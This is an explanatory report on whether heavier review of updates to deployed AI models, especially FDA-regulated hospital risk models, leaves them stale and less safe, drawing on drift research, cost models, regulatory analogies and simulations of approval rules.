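# Does Heavier Review of Model Updates Leave Deployed AI Systems Stale and Less Safe?

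## What it takes to update a deployed model

A deployed model is a trained AI model that people or other computer systems are using now. Examples include the models that compute risk scores for hospital patients, filter spam and generate chatbots' answers. The organisations that run these models keep changing them after release. An update is any change to a deployed model's behaviour, whether by retraining it on newer data, adjusting its scores, releasing a new version or, in a chatbot, adding a safety filter or changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation).

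Any update can cause a regression, which is a failure in something that worked before. In a review, someone who did not build the update examines it and can block it, reverse it or send it back. A review can be as light as a colleague reading the test results or as heavy as a government agency studying evidence for months. Prior approval rules forbid a team to release an update until someone outside the team has agreed to it. Notification rules let the team release the update once it has reported it, and any review comes afterwards.

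Reviewing an update before release takes time, and people keep using the old version in the meantime. Heavier review therefore makes deployed AI safer only if it prevents more harm by catching bad updates than it causes by delaying good ones.

### One update, from proposal to release

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that estimates, every few minutes, the chance that a patient will die during the current stay. Its inputs are heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and laboratory results, and a high estimate alerts an emergency team. Two years after launch, nurses at several hospitals complain that the alerts go off too often. The company's engineers propose retraining the model.

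Updating a deployed model first requires new data, which is hard to get. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) describes the work involved. Someone has to diagnose what changed, collect and label representative cases, and check that the retrained model has not lost abilities it had before (catastrophic forgetting). A hospital model's own success can also distort the new data. If an alert brings the emergency team and the patient survives, the record looks like a false alarm. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) points out that a more effective model will therefore appear to decay faster.

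Next the engineers test the new version against the old one on data from recent patients. Feng and colleagues warn that an update can improve average accuracy and still do worse for some group of patients, so the choice of measure matters.

The update then goes through internal sign-off. US medical device makers must review, approve and document design changes whether or not a regulator looks at them, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017).

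Whether FDA oversees a model depends on what the model is for. In January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software, FDA counts software as a device under its oversight if it predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements so that staff can step up care at once. FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant to help doctors and patients plan. The invented model falls under FDA oversight.

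The company must then decide whether the change needs a new submission, called a 510(k). Under the 2017 guidance, it does if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. A change meant to significantly improve patients' outcomes or reduce a known risk will likely need a submission, while one that only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the device to the specification FDA last cleared likely will not. US law calls the 510(k) a "premarket notification", but the company may not sell the changed device until FDA clears it. The updates that could help patients most are therefore among those that have to wait. The company can avoid a new submission if it already holds a predetermined change control plan, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes as an advance agreement on specific planned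 changes and how the company will test them.

Hospitals still have to put a cleared update into use. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* argues that vendors may supply updates but each hospital remains responsible for authorising them locally, and that a version change should trigger a reassessment proportionate to the change. Some hospitals will do this in a week and others will take a year. Vendors and hospitals can also divide the work in different ways. A vendor can pool data from many sites but judges its own product, while a hospital can choose the measures that matter to it but sees only its own patients. Feng and colleagues think a shared arrangement is most likely.

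The company bears much of the expense of updating a model before any outsider sees the update. This complicates the argument that heavier review leaves models stale, because a model can go years without updates just because retraining is hard.

### Kinds of update, and who may review them

Medical statisticians sort updates by how much of the model they change, and *Learning from drops* lists the usual options from smallest to largest. If a model still ranks patients correctly but its percentages are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. If the links between inputs and outcomes have changed, the team may need to revise the model by re-estimating some or all of those links, and it can extend the model with new inputs. The largest update is to refit the model from scratch or replace it. Larger updates can handle more complicated changes in the world, but they need more data and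 pick up more noise from it.

| Kind of update | What changes in practice | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Patients keep their order of risk, but a score of 20% becomes 12% | Company staff; the hospital; FDA if the new scores could significantly affect care |
| Revision or extension | Breathing rate counts for less, or a new blood test becomes an input | The same, with a submission to FDA more likely |
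| Refitting or replacement | A new model produces the scores | The same, usually with the fullest testing |
| Security patch, or repair to the cleared specification | The surrounding software; predictions should stay as FDA cleared them | Company staff; usually no new submission |
| System prompt or safety filter (language models) | The instructions or screening around the model | The developer's own staff; a customer or regulator if contract or law gives them a say |

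### Drift and staleness

Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives (X), or in how those inputs relate to the right answer (Y). The first form is a change in the mix of cases, P(X). During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospital staff had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert because it could not handle the changed patient population, as *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* recounts.

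The second form is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of an outcome for a given set of inputs. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths using data from before vaccination. After the vaccine came into wide use, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk, because patients with the same inputs would be less likely to die.

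Adversaries who adapt can deliberately produce either form. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers rewrite malicious software partly to evade detectors. A detector that stays the same is easier for them to evade.

The speed of drift also matters. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift from slower kinds and notes that some drift recurs, for example seasonally. A six-month approval might do little damage where change is slow, but where drift is seasonal, a model updated for winter could be released in summer.

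Staleness is the loss of performance or safety from running an old version when a better one could be in use. It is distinct from drift, and either can occur without the other. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) observes that a shift in the data need not lead to significant degradation, so a model can drift and still do its job. Conversely, in a hospital where nothing has changed, a model becomes stale on the day the company finishes a version that identifies more dying patients. In the first weeks of a pandemic, a model may do badly without being stale, because nobody yet has the data to build a better one. Review can be blamed only for the time when a better version exists, or would have existed if the team had thought it worth building.

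Avoiding staleness does not always require constant updating. In malware experiments, Berruz Chungata and colleagues found that models retrained only when there were signs of drift were almost as accurate as models retrained on a fixed schedule, with far fewer retrainings. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that retraining one kidney-injury model once and recalibrating it twice over six years gave better calibration than leaving the original unchanged.

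Net risk is the expected harm from faulty updates plus the expected harm from staleness. In an invented example, an old hospital model misses four more dying patients a month, across all customers, than a sound update would. One update in ten has a hidden fault that would cause 100 extra misses before anyone withdrew it. Releasing updates at once would therefore cause an expected 10 extra misses per update. A six-month review that catches every fault would delay the nine sound updates in ten, causing about 22 (0.9 × 6 × 4). The two policies would carry equal risk if the review took a little under three months. With a bad enough fault or a small enough improvement, the six-month review would be safer.

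### Four responses to a costly review

Teams that face a slow or expensive review can simply go through it each time. They can also respond in four other ways.

**Freezing** means leaving the model as it is. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published accounts of 56 prediction models in clinical use and found reports of updates for only seven, mostly recalibrations. Freezing therefore seems to be common, although a paper written around a model's launch would miss later updates. The count also doesn't show why models were left unchanged. Heavy review is one possible reason, but Ong and colleagues suggest another in academic medicine, where researchers may expect more grants and prestigious publications from new models than from maintaining old ones.

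**Batching** means saving up changes for a rare, large release. Batch size is the amount of change released at once. The hospital company might hold a recalibration, two new inputs and a dozen repairs for one annual submission. But under FDA's 2017 guidance, if only one of several changes needs a submission, the company may release the others immediately, provided they work independently of that change.

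**Routing around review** means making a change through a channel that no reviewer checks. For example, a company could change the alerts hospitals receive without touching its model, by advising them to raise the alert threshold in a settings menu.

**Relabelling** keeps a change inside the official process but describes it as something that needs less review, such as by calling a retrained model a "bug fix". In its guidance, FDA lists names such as "patch" and "tweak" and treats all of them as design changes. FDA also tells companies to compare each new version with the one it last cleared, so a series of small changes can together require a submission.

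Freezing a model or batching its updates keeps users on an old version for longer. Relabelling updates or routing around review can get the new version out quickly, along with any faults it has. If teams evade a heavy review, it may therefore cause little staleness without making anyone safer.

### The claim and its rival

The case against heavy review is a chain of five claims:

1. Heavier review raises the cost of each update.
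2. Updates become rarer and larger.
3. Users spend longer on a stale model.
4. Large releases fail more than small ones.
5. Total harm rises.

The chain can break at any link. If labelling data already accounts for most of the cost of an update, heavier review may barely change a team's plans. Less frequent updates do not make a system stale if no better version was ready. The fourth link needs particular care because the usual measure is the change failure rate, the share of released changes that cause an incident or that the team has to reverse. Twelve monthly releases with a 2% failure rate produce 0.24 expected failures a year, while one annual release with a 15% rate produces 0.15. The annual release is far more likely to fail than any single monthly one, but it produces fewer expected failures over the year, so which schedule does more harm depends on how severe each failure is and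 how long it takes to repair. Even if the first four links hold, the fifth requires that the added harm exceed the harm the review prevents.

The opposing claim is that review stops harmful updates and makes teams prepare better ones. Updates do go wrong in ways their developers miss. Feng and colleagues cite work on predictive policing in which continual retraining on observed crime data could send officers back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because of a misleading pattern in its training data, and warns that a model that keeps learning after release could pick up similar errors. It adds that doctors have to judge how far to trust a model's output, and that a model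 may change too quickly for them to do this. On this view, updating less often is partly a benefit, because an old version whose faults are known can be safer than a new one whose faults have yet to be found.

The second half of the opposing claim concerns what teams do before a reviewer sees the update. A team that must defend its update to a sceptical outsider has a reason to run the extra test on elderly patients, and may drop a bad update before submitting it. If so, the number of updates that reviewers reject understates what review achieves.

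No single kind of evidence can settle whether heavier review leaves deployed models stale and less safe. Theory can show under what assumptions heavier review leads to rarer and larger updates, but not how burdensome review actually is. Simulations can run the same updates through several approval rules and count the harm exactly, though researchers have to choose how many of the updates are bad. Measurements over time show what happens to models that nobody updates, without showing why nobody updated them. Such measurements are also scarce in medicine. Feng and colleagues found very few studies of maintenance methods, and note that the random date shifts used to protect patients' privacy in public datasets also blur the changes researchers want to measure.

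Surveys can compare software teams that have heavy approval with those that have light approval, but an organisation may have imposed heavy approval because its releases kept failing. Records of individual changes do not rely on memory or self-report, but teams tend to make their hardest changes in their largest releases, which makes release size look more dangerous than it is. Regulatory records give dates and counts for the updates that companies submitted but omit the ones they never proposed. Although incident reports can show in detail how an update did harm, they are a poor guide to staleness because a patient whom an outdated model misses may never appear in one.

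## Theory: how the cost of a review changes the timing and size of updates

Costly reviews make updates rarer and larger for the same reason that costly deliveries make a factory order parts in bulk. In 1913 Ford W. Harris published a formula for how many parts to order at once. Each order has a fixed cost for paperwork and delivery, so ordering in bulk saves money, but it also means paying to store more parts. A team maintaining a deployed model faces a similar choice, because each review has a cost but the model falls a little further behind with each month that passes without an update.

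### The best interval between updates

Suppose that an update costs *K* to take through review, and that the harm from staleness grows by *a* each month. If the team updates the model every *T* months, the harm climbs from zero to *aT* and then falls back to zero, so it averages *aT*/2 a month. The team also pays *K* once every *T* months, or *K*/*T* a month. The total monthly cost is:

*K*/*T* + *aT*/2

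A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*K*/*a*)

Both costs have to be in the same units, so someone must decide how many hours of an engineer's time are worth one missed diagnosis. The interval between updates grows with the square root of the review cost, so a review that costs four times as much only doubles the interval. If the team keeps thinking of changes at the same rate, each update also contains twice as many changes.

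The formula treats *K* as a fixed cost per submission, such as a fee, an application form or a slot at a monthly committee meeting. Other review costs grow with the amount of change, as when reviewers spend an hour on each altered input. Their total is the same whether a team submits ten changes together or one at a time, so they give it no reason to batch, though they may discourage it from making the changes at all. Reinertsen, in *Towards Developing Accelerators in Half the Time*, likewise argues that small batches in engineering projects become practical when the fixed cost of each batch falls, as it did in software once teams automated their testing.

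Review also takes time. If it lasts *L* months, a new version is *L* months out of date on release and stays that much further behind until the next one arrives. This adds *aL* to the monthly harm however often the team updates, so the delay hurts users without changing the best interval between updates.

Studies of when to retrain models use the same trade-off but differ in which costs they count. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs a "staleness cost" against the resources needed to train on new data. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) also counts the experts who deploy and maintain the model, and notes that deploying a new model generally brings a higher risk. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) explicitly includes the costs of validation and governance, which cover the cost of a review.

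If updates cost enough, the best policy is to freeze the model. Regol and colleagues prove that over a horizon of *H* periods, the best schedule contains at most *H* − √(α/*g*) retrainings. Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period, and *g* is the most that one more period's data can change the model's error rate. Suppose a team plans over 12 monthly periods and *g* is one percentage point (0.01). If α is 1, the team should retrain at most twice. If a new approval requirement raises α to 1.5, the bound falls below zero and the team should not retrain at all.

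### Light and heavy review compared

A hypothetical example shows when heavier review is worthwhile. Without review, updates would cause 5 units of harm a month, no matter how the team batches them. A light review costs 4 units per update, causes no delay and prevents 20% of that harm. A heavy review costs 36 units per update, takes two months and prevents 80%. Because the heavy review costs nine times as much, the team updates a third as often.

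| Drift | Review | Months between updates | Monthly harm from staleness | Monthly harm from faulty updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (*a* = 2) | Light | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Fast (*a* = 2) | Heavy | 6 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Medium (*a* = 0.5) | Light | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (*a* = 0.5) | Heavy | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Slow (*a* = 0.2) | Light | 6.3 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Slow (*a* = 0.2) | Heavy | 19 | 2.3 | 1 | 3.3 |

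Light review is much safer when drift is fast, and heavy review is safer when drift is slow. This comparison counts harm to users but not the cost of the reviews. With that cost included, heavy review still has a slightly lower total when drift is slow, at 5.2 against 5.3.

More generally, heavy review reduces total harm if the additional failure harm it prevents is greater than:

√(*a*/2) × (√*K*heavy − √*K*light) + *a* × (*L*heavy − *L*light)

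The first part is the harm from updating less often, and the second is the harm from waiting for the reviewers. In the example, heavy review prevents 3 more units of harm a month than light review, and the two sides are equal when *a* = 0.5.

Reducing the cost or delay of heavy review can matter as much as making it lighter. With fast drift, total harm under heavy review would fall from 11 to 7 if the two-month delay were removed, or if the cost were cut to 4 and the delay kept. A low-cost, immediate review that still caught 80% of the harm would reduce the total to 3, half the total under light review.

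Being able to undo a bad update weakens the case for heavy review. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) criticises earlier work on retraining budgets for considering only when to retrain, and adds the options of alerting staff and rolling back to an earlier version. If quick rollback halved the harm from every faulty update, light review would be slightly safer even with slow drift, at 2.6 units against 2.8 for heavy review.

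Heavy review also works only if updates go through it. If half of all changes escape it, it prevents 40% of the harm from faulty updates instead of 80%, and that harm rises from 1 unit to 3. With slow drift, total harm then rises from 3.3 units to 5.3 if staleness stays the same, which is worse than under light review. But changes that escape review may reach users sooner, and light review is still safer unless this cuts the harm from staleness by about 30%. With fast drift, evasion can reduce total harm. If it halved the harm from staleness from 10 units to 5, the total would fall from 11 to 8, although it might be unwise to rely on sending twice as many changes through the fast channel when one of them is dangerous.

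### When large releases are riskier than small ones

So far the example assumes that failure risk is proportional to batch size. Three changes then cause the same expected harm whether the team releases them together or separately, so batching affects staleness but not the harm from faulty updates. This assumption is reasonable if the changes don't affect one another and the team can repair each fault on its own.

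Batching reduces failure harm if much of the risk comes from releasing itself. For example, installing a new version might interrupt a hospital's alerts for an hour, whether the version contains one change or ten. If all the risk came from releasing, updating a third as often would cut the failure harm under heavy review from 1 unit to 0.33. Staff also have to get used to each new version, and one large change might confuse them less than a series of small ones.

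Batching increases failure harm if changes interfere with each other. A recalibration and a new input might each work alone but push the same patients' scores too high when combined. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the batch size. If risk grows the same way, a batch three times as large causes nine times the harm per release, or three times the harm per month because releases are a third as frequent. Heavy review would then leave 3 units of failure harm instead of 1. Even with slow drift, its total harm would be 5.3, compared with 4.6 for light review.

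Large batches can also make failures last longer. When a release with a dozen changes goes wrong, engineers have to work out which change caused the problem. They can reverse the whole release while they look, but users then lose the eleven good changes too. This report later looks at change records to see whether large releases fail disproportionately.

A team that bears the harm from these failures has a reason to release at shorter intervals than the formula gives. If the extra failure harm grows by *b* for each month of waiting, the best interval falls to √(2*K*/(*a* + 2*b*)). Batching is therefore most dangerous when the team doesn't bear that harm.

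### Uneven drift and crowded queues

Drift rarely causes harm at the steady rate the formula assumes. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated models with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new version took effect. In one set-up, the team could retrain every 500 steps, but each new version took 520 steps to reach users, and the next retraining could not start until then. The team therefore missed every other slot and made about 10 updates instead of 20.

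For models retrained on a schedule, lengthening the delay from 11 steps to 520 reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when the data changed once, whether abruptly or gradually. After a single change, one good update can restore most of the lost accuracy, even if it comes late. When the data kept switching between two patterns, the longer delay reduced accuracy by 4.9 points.

The delay helped in one case, when Dasari tested a rule that retrained the model whenever its recent error rate passed a threshold. With a short delay, the rule used up its retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change arrived. A longer delay limited these unnecessary retrainings, and accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%. A slow review could similarly protect users from updates made in response to noise, though a better trigger would do so without delaying the updates they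 need.

A fixed schedule is also a poor guide to when a particular model needs updating. Katz proposes changing a forecasting model's form when the expected loss from keeping it exceeds the cost of changing it, and shows that this rule reduces to a fixed interval when evidence against the old form builds up at a constant rate. In tests on 47,982 monthly data series, changing the form made little difference on average, so a low-cost fixed schedule did about as well as full updating. For such series *a* is close to zero, and a slow review would do little harm. In computer security, *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* finds that some rules based only on elapsed time or severity are never the best choice, and that there may be no single rule that suits every system.

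The delay *L* also varies with how busy the reviewers are. Reinertsen uses a standard queueing model in which jobs arrive at unpredictable times and take unpredictable amounts of work. In that model, a job takes 1/(1 − *u*) times as long as the work itself, where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. A review that needs one week of work takes five weeks on average if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and twenty weeks at 95%.

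This makes it risky to ask for smaller updates without changing the review. If every small update needs the same paperwork as a large one, splitting releases could overload the reviewers and make everyone wait longer. But large releases can get caught in what Reinertsen describes as a vicious circle, in which big projects attract more scrutiny, the scrutiny makes them take longer, and the long wait encourages people to add still more. A team that can change its model only once a year has good reason to put every change it can into that release.

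### Who bears the harm and who gets the blame

The best update interval for the company may be longer than the best one for society. The company pays for its engineers and its applications, but patients bear much of the harm when an old model misses something. If the company bears only a quarter of the harm from staleness, it acts as if *a* were a quarter of its true value and waits twice as long between updates.

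In the medium-drift example, heavy review does more harm than light review when the people deciding whether to update don't suffer from the delay. Under light review, the interval between updates goes from 4 months to 8, and total harm rises from 5 to 6. Under heavy review, the interval goes from 12 months to 24, and total harm rises from 5 to 8.

The vendor and its customers can each cause delay. *Security Patch Management* models a similar situation as a game between a software vendor, which decides when to release security fixes, and a firm, which decides when to install them. A hospital deciding when to install a cleared update is in the firm's position, so faster releases alone may not help its patients.

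Fear of blame can also make reviewers cautious. Investigators can trace a harmful update to the reviewer who approved it, but if a reviewer delays a good update, nobody may ever identify the patients it would have helped. Suppose a sound update would prevent 25 units of harm and a faulty one would cause 100. Approving the update reduces expected harm if the chance of a fault is below 20%. But a reviewer who gets the full blame for bad approvals and only a tenth of the blame for lost benefits will approve it only if the chance is below about 2.4%. The reviewer will refuse updates with risks between those two figures or send them back for more tests, even though releasing them would do more good than harm on average.

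Direct evidence on how this affects reviewers of AI updates is lacking, but a related asymmetry appears in politics. Stavins (2005) observes in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that when a rule might make firms relocate, those who would lose their jobs are surer of their position than those who would gain. Legislators therefore tend to favour the status quo. Reviewers can face the opposite pressure if their employer wants a product out quickly. For example, an internal reviewer whose manager has promised customers a release date may worry more about blocking a good update than about approving a bad one.

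Review can also correct a bad incentive. A company that ignores most of the harm from staleness may also ignore most of the harm from faulty updates, and so test too little. Removing the review would let it update more often, but it would still test too little.

### The update problem

These trade-offs are especially sharp for medical regulators when a model can keep learning after release. Once a regulator has found a model safe and effective, it can authorise only the version it examined or let the model go on learning from new data. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, call this choice the "update problem". A "locked" model always gives the same answer to the same input, while an "adaptive" one may not.

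Locking a model makes its approval meaningful, since patients get the version that reviewers saw, but it also discourages the manufacturer from updating it. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, predicted that manufacturers would "probably be inclined not to update" their products. Another review takes money and effort, and proposing an improvement also signals that the current product has a deficiency. If the regulator then refuses or delays the update, the company must keep selling a product it has implied is deficient. *K* can therefore be much larger than the application fee.

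Dasari's simulations give an idea of how much accuracy a locked model can lose. On an artificial data stream, a model that learned from every new example was right 77.4% of the time after the data changed. A locked model was right 65.8% of the time if the team retrained it on a schedule, and 50.5% if nobody retrained it. On real loan data the figures were 71.5%, 70.4% and 48.9%, so scheduled retraining recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by locking the model. However, these models received the right answer immediately after each prediction. A hospital may wait weeks to learn a patient's outcome, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

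Letting a model learn freely creates other risks. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that an attacker who corrupts an adaptive model's input data could affect all its future uses, while an attack on a locked model affects only individual outputs. Copies at different hospitals can also start to behave differently as each learns from local patients. A regulator might then have to monitor every copy, which would raise the cost of oversight again.

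Even an update that looks better on every technical measure can fail in use. Gerke and colleagues discuss an FDA example in which a company retrains a patient monitor to warn staff 15 minutes before a patient becomes unstable. The new version misses no more cases and gives no more false alarms than the old one. But if staff see nothing wrong when the alarm sounds, they may start to ignore it. A review that tests how nurses respond could catch this problem, unlike automated tests on past data.

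Babic and colleagues argue that the choice between locked and adaptive models distracts from the main risks, which include drift and models that treat similar patients differently. They want regulators to focus on continuous monitoring and rely less on plans that describe future changes in advance. Monitoring could find faulty updates after release without adding to *K* or *L*, but the fault would affect some patients before monitoring detected it. FDA's predetermined change control plans do describe changes in advance, so they lower the cost of an update only if the company foresaw it.

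### Stricter rules for new plant than for old

Environmental law offers decades of evidence on what happens when improving something is regulated more strictly than leaving it alone. Under "vintage-differentiated regulation", newer cars, factories or power plants must meet stricter standards than older ones. Legislators often see this as fair, and pollution controls are usually cheaper to fit to a new plant than to an old one. Stavins reviewed the theory and evidence on the side effects of such rules.

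The theory of when owners replace machines resembles the model of update intervals. Machines cost more to maintain as they age, and an owner scraps one when its upkeep exceeds what it earns. A rule that makes new machines more expensive discourages firms from buying them. The old machines then face less competition and earn more, so owners keep repairing them for longer. If new machines would have been cleaner than old ones even without a stricter standard, imposing that standard on new machines can increase pollution for a while.

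This seems to have happened with American cars. In research that Stavins describes, Howard Gruenspecht estimated that the 1981 emissions standards reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years, as people kept their old cars. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. The increases reversed as the old cars left the road, and by 1990 carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower.

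The evidence on power plants is more mixed. Maloney and Brady (1988) concluded that regulation had delayed the retirement of old plants and that the delay had harmed the environment. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) found that regulation had increased the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins suggests this is because plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so newer ones may not have been much cleaner. If so, the older plants were not stale in the sense used for AI models.

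The closest parallel to model updates is how the US New Source Review programme treats changes to existing power plants. An old plant is exempt from the strict rules until its owner makes a major modification that increases emissions. Even an upgrade that makes the plant more efficient can count, because the plant is then likely to run for more hours and so emit more. Owners therefore have a reason to put off improvements. Enforcement cases that began in 1999 also alleged that utilities had passed off major upgrades as routine maintenance.

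Stavins expects the side effects to be worst when equipment lasts a long time, new versions are much cleaner than old ones, and old equipment gets dirtier with age. The second and third conditions fit AI models that are improving quickly or drifting. The formula also gives a large *a* in these cases.

The analogy has limits. Keeping a cleared medical model in use may be less dangerous than keeping an old power plant, because the model has passed a review and the plant may never have met the modern standard. Emissions standards also require a known improvement in every new plant, while a review of a model update helps only if it finds a fault or makes the team more careful. Finally, the harm from car standards faded as drivers replaced their cars, but a company that must seek approval for every major update faces the same cost each time.

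## Simulations: approval rules tested on streams of updates

The worked examples of light and heavy review relied on assumptions about how much harm each one prevents, but researchers can measure this in a simulation. They write a program that acts as the developer and proposes a new version of a model at each time step. An approval rule tests the proposal and either releases it or keeps the current version. Because the researchers know how good each version is, they can count the bad updates the rule let through and the good ones it held back, then repeat the simulation with another rule.

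### Bio-creep

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) makes the strongest formal case for strict review. It studies "bio-creep", a problem known from drug trials. Some trials only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared with the last one to pass, small losses can add up.

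The same can happen to a hospital model. Suppose it flags 90% of dying patients (its sensitivity), and a rule accepts any update that is at most two points worse than the current version. Five updates, each 1.5 points worse than the last, could all pass, leaving sensitivity at 82.5%. Comparing each update with the original model would have stopped the second one, which was three points below the original. A well-meaning company might propose such updates because it wants a cheaper model with fewer inputs, or because it has repeatedly overfitted its training data.

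Repeated testing creates a separate problem, because any test on a limited sample will sometimes pass a harmful update by chance. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) give the formula in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*. If each of *G* harmful updates independently has a chance η of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − η)^*G*. With η at 5%, that chance is 64% if all of 20 updates are harmful and about 10% if only two are, so the risk depends heavily on how many harmful updates developers propose.

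Feng, Emerson and Simon designed a strict two-part rule to address both problems. An update must pass testing against every version approved so far, which stops small losses from adding up. The rule also has an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps to 0.2. Each round of testing uses some of the budget, which is restored when that round leaves the window. A variant of the rule adds extra budget whenever a version proves better than the previous best.

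The simulated models classified people as sick or healthy. To pass a comparison, an update had to improve either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy people the model correctly clears) and be at most five points worse on the other. The table gives average sensitivity over each run.

| Updates proposed | Never update | Approve everything | Compare with current version | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
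| Gradually getting worse | 78.8% | Model becomes useless | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| Alternately improving and worsening | 69.7% | 76.2% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| Retrained on growing data | 57.4% | 92.2% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Large improvements | 68.2% | 79.0% | 77.1% | 75.3% |

In the first scenario, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated. The rule that compared updates only with the current version approved about nine of them over 200 steps, and sensitivity ended at 71.5%. The strict rule approved about one, and sensitivity ended at 77.8%.

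In the other three scenarios, the strict rule did slightly worse than the rule that allowed bio-creep. When the developer kept retraining on more data, the strict rule also did almost ten points worse than approving everything, because its caution left the deployed model stale. That gap had nearly closed by the end of the run, because the developer eventually proposed versions so much better that they passed even a cautious test. Never updating was best only when the updates were getting worse.

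The case for strictness therefore depends on how often developers propose a run of slightly harmful updates, and the researchers built the first scenario to produce such a run. Their strict rule is also an automatic statistical test. It needs time to collect data but involves no application fee or committee, so its success doesn't show that more paperwork would make models safer.

These four scenarios assume that the patient population stays the same. In another test, conditions fluctuated so that sometimes the old version performed better and sometimes the new ones did, although the new ones were worse on average. The strict rule approved new versions while they were performing well and averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. Feng, Emerson and Simon advise checking that the ranking of versions is fairly stable before relying on their rules. They also suggest a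 full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic rule approving updates in between.

### A limit that lasts for the life of the system

Sun and colleagues set a limit on the chance of ever releasing a bad version, however many updates a developer proposes. They studied AI agents that analyse data to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance to the body. The agents were supposed to wrongly answer "yes" no more than 5% of the time.

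The "continual validation" method freezes each proposed version and tests it on newly simulated studies in which the right answer is "no". The allowance for error is divided by the square of the update's number, so in the experiments the first update gets about 0.24% and the tenth about 0.0024%. The allowances have a finite sum even if the updates never end, which keeps the lifetime risk of releasing a version above the limit at or below 0.5%. Later updates need more test data, but the amount grows slowly.

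The researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 propose ten updates in each of 20 runs. In the drug example:

- Releasing every update put a version above the 5% limit into use in all 20 runs, with a worst error rate of 9.8%.
- Releasing updates that showed better detection of true equivalence also broke the limit in all 20 runs, because this rule did not check for false positives.
- Reusing one fixed set of test studies broke the limit in four runs.
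- Allowing only configurations listed and tested in advance never broke it, but achieved just 52% of the detection power of an ideal rule.
- Continual validation never broke it and achieved 82%.

The 52% figure shows how much a plan that lists permitted changes in advance can lose by excluding improvements that nobody foresaw.

A second example, in which the agent decided whether to launch shopping app features, supports the idea that review makes developers propose better updates. In one run, Claude proposed checking the sales data every day, which raised the rate of mistaken launches to 17%. After the validator rejected this, Claude designed a rule that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence. The final version's error rate was 4.3%. Here the benefit came from a quick, informative rejection, which a slow review might not provide.

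### Learning to approve

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, dropped the assumption of a constant population. No single approval policy is best in every environment, so Feng's method, "learning to approve", tries several and learns which to trust:

1. The developer proposes a new version.
2. Each candidate policy chooses among the available versions. One policy always takes the newest. Another runs statistical tests and picks the version with the best record. A third gradually shifts towards versions that have done well recently. A fourth always abstains, meaning that it makes no prediction.
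3. The method combines these choices, giving every policy equal weight at first.
4. For each patient, the system either makes a prediction or abstains. Abstaining has a fixed cost, which might represent referring the patient to a doctor or ordering another test.
5. When the outcomes arrive, the method multiplies each policy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where the loss measures its errors and λ sets the speed of learning. It then rescales the weights to add up to one.

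Feng's simulations used a λ of about 1.6. At that speed, if two policies start with equal weight and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 per step, the one with the lower loss has 58% of the weight after one step and 83% after five.

The option to abstain controls the error. Abstaining incurs a known loss, so if every model starts doing badly, the policy that always abstains gains weight. Feng proved that the expected average loss will not exceed the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin, as long as the population changes by no more than a set amount between steps.

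In simulations of 50 steps with 75 new cases each, the testing policy did well when the population was stable but badly when the population shifted with each approval. The policy that followed recent performance showed the opposite pattern. The learning-to-approve method, with 12 candidate policies, matched or beat the best of the four basic policies in every scenario. It abstained more as harmful shifts continued and less when conditions were stable.

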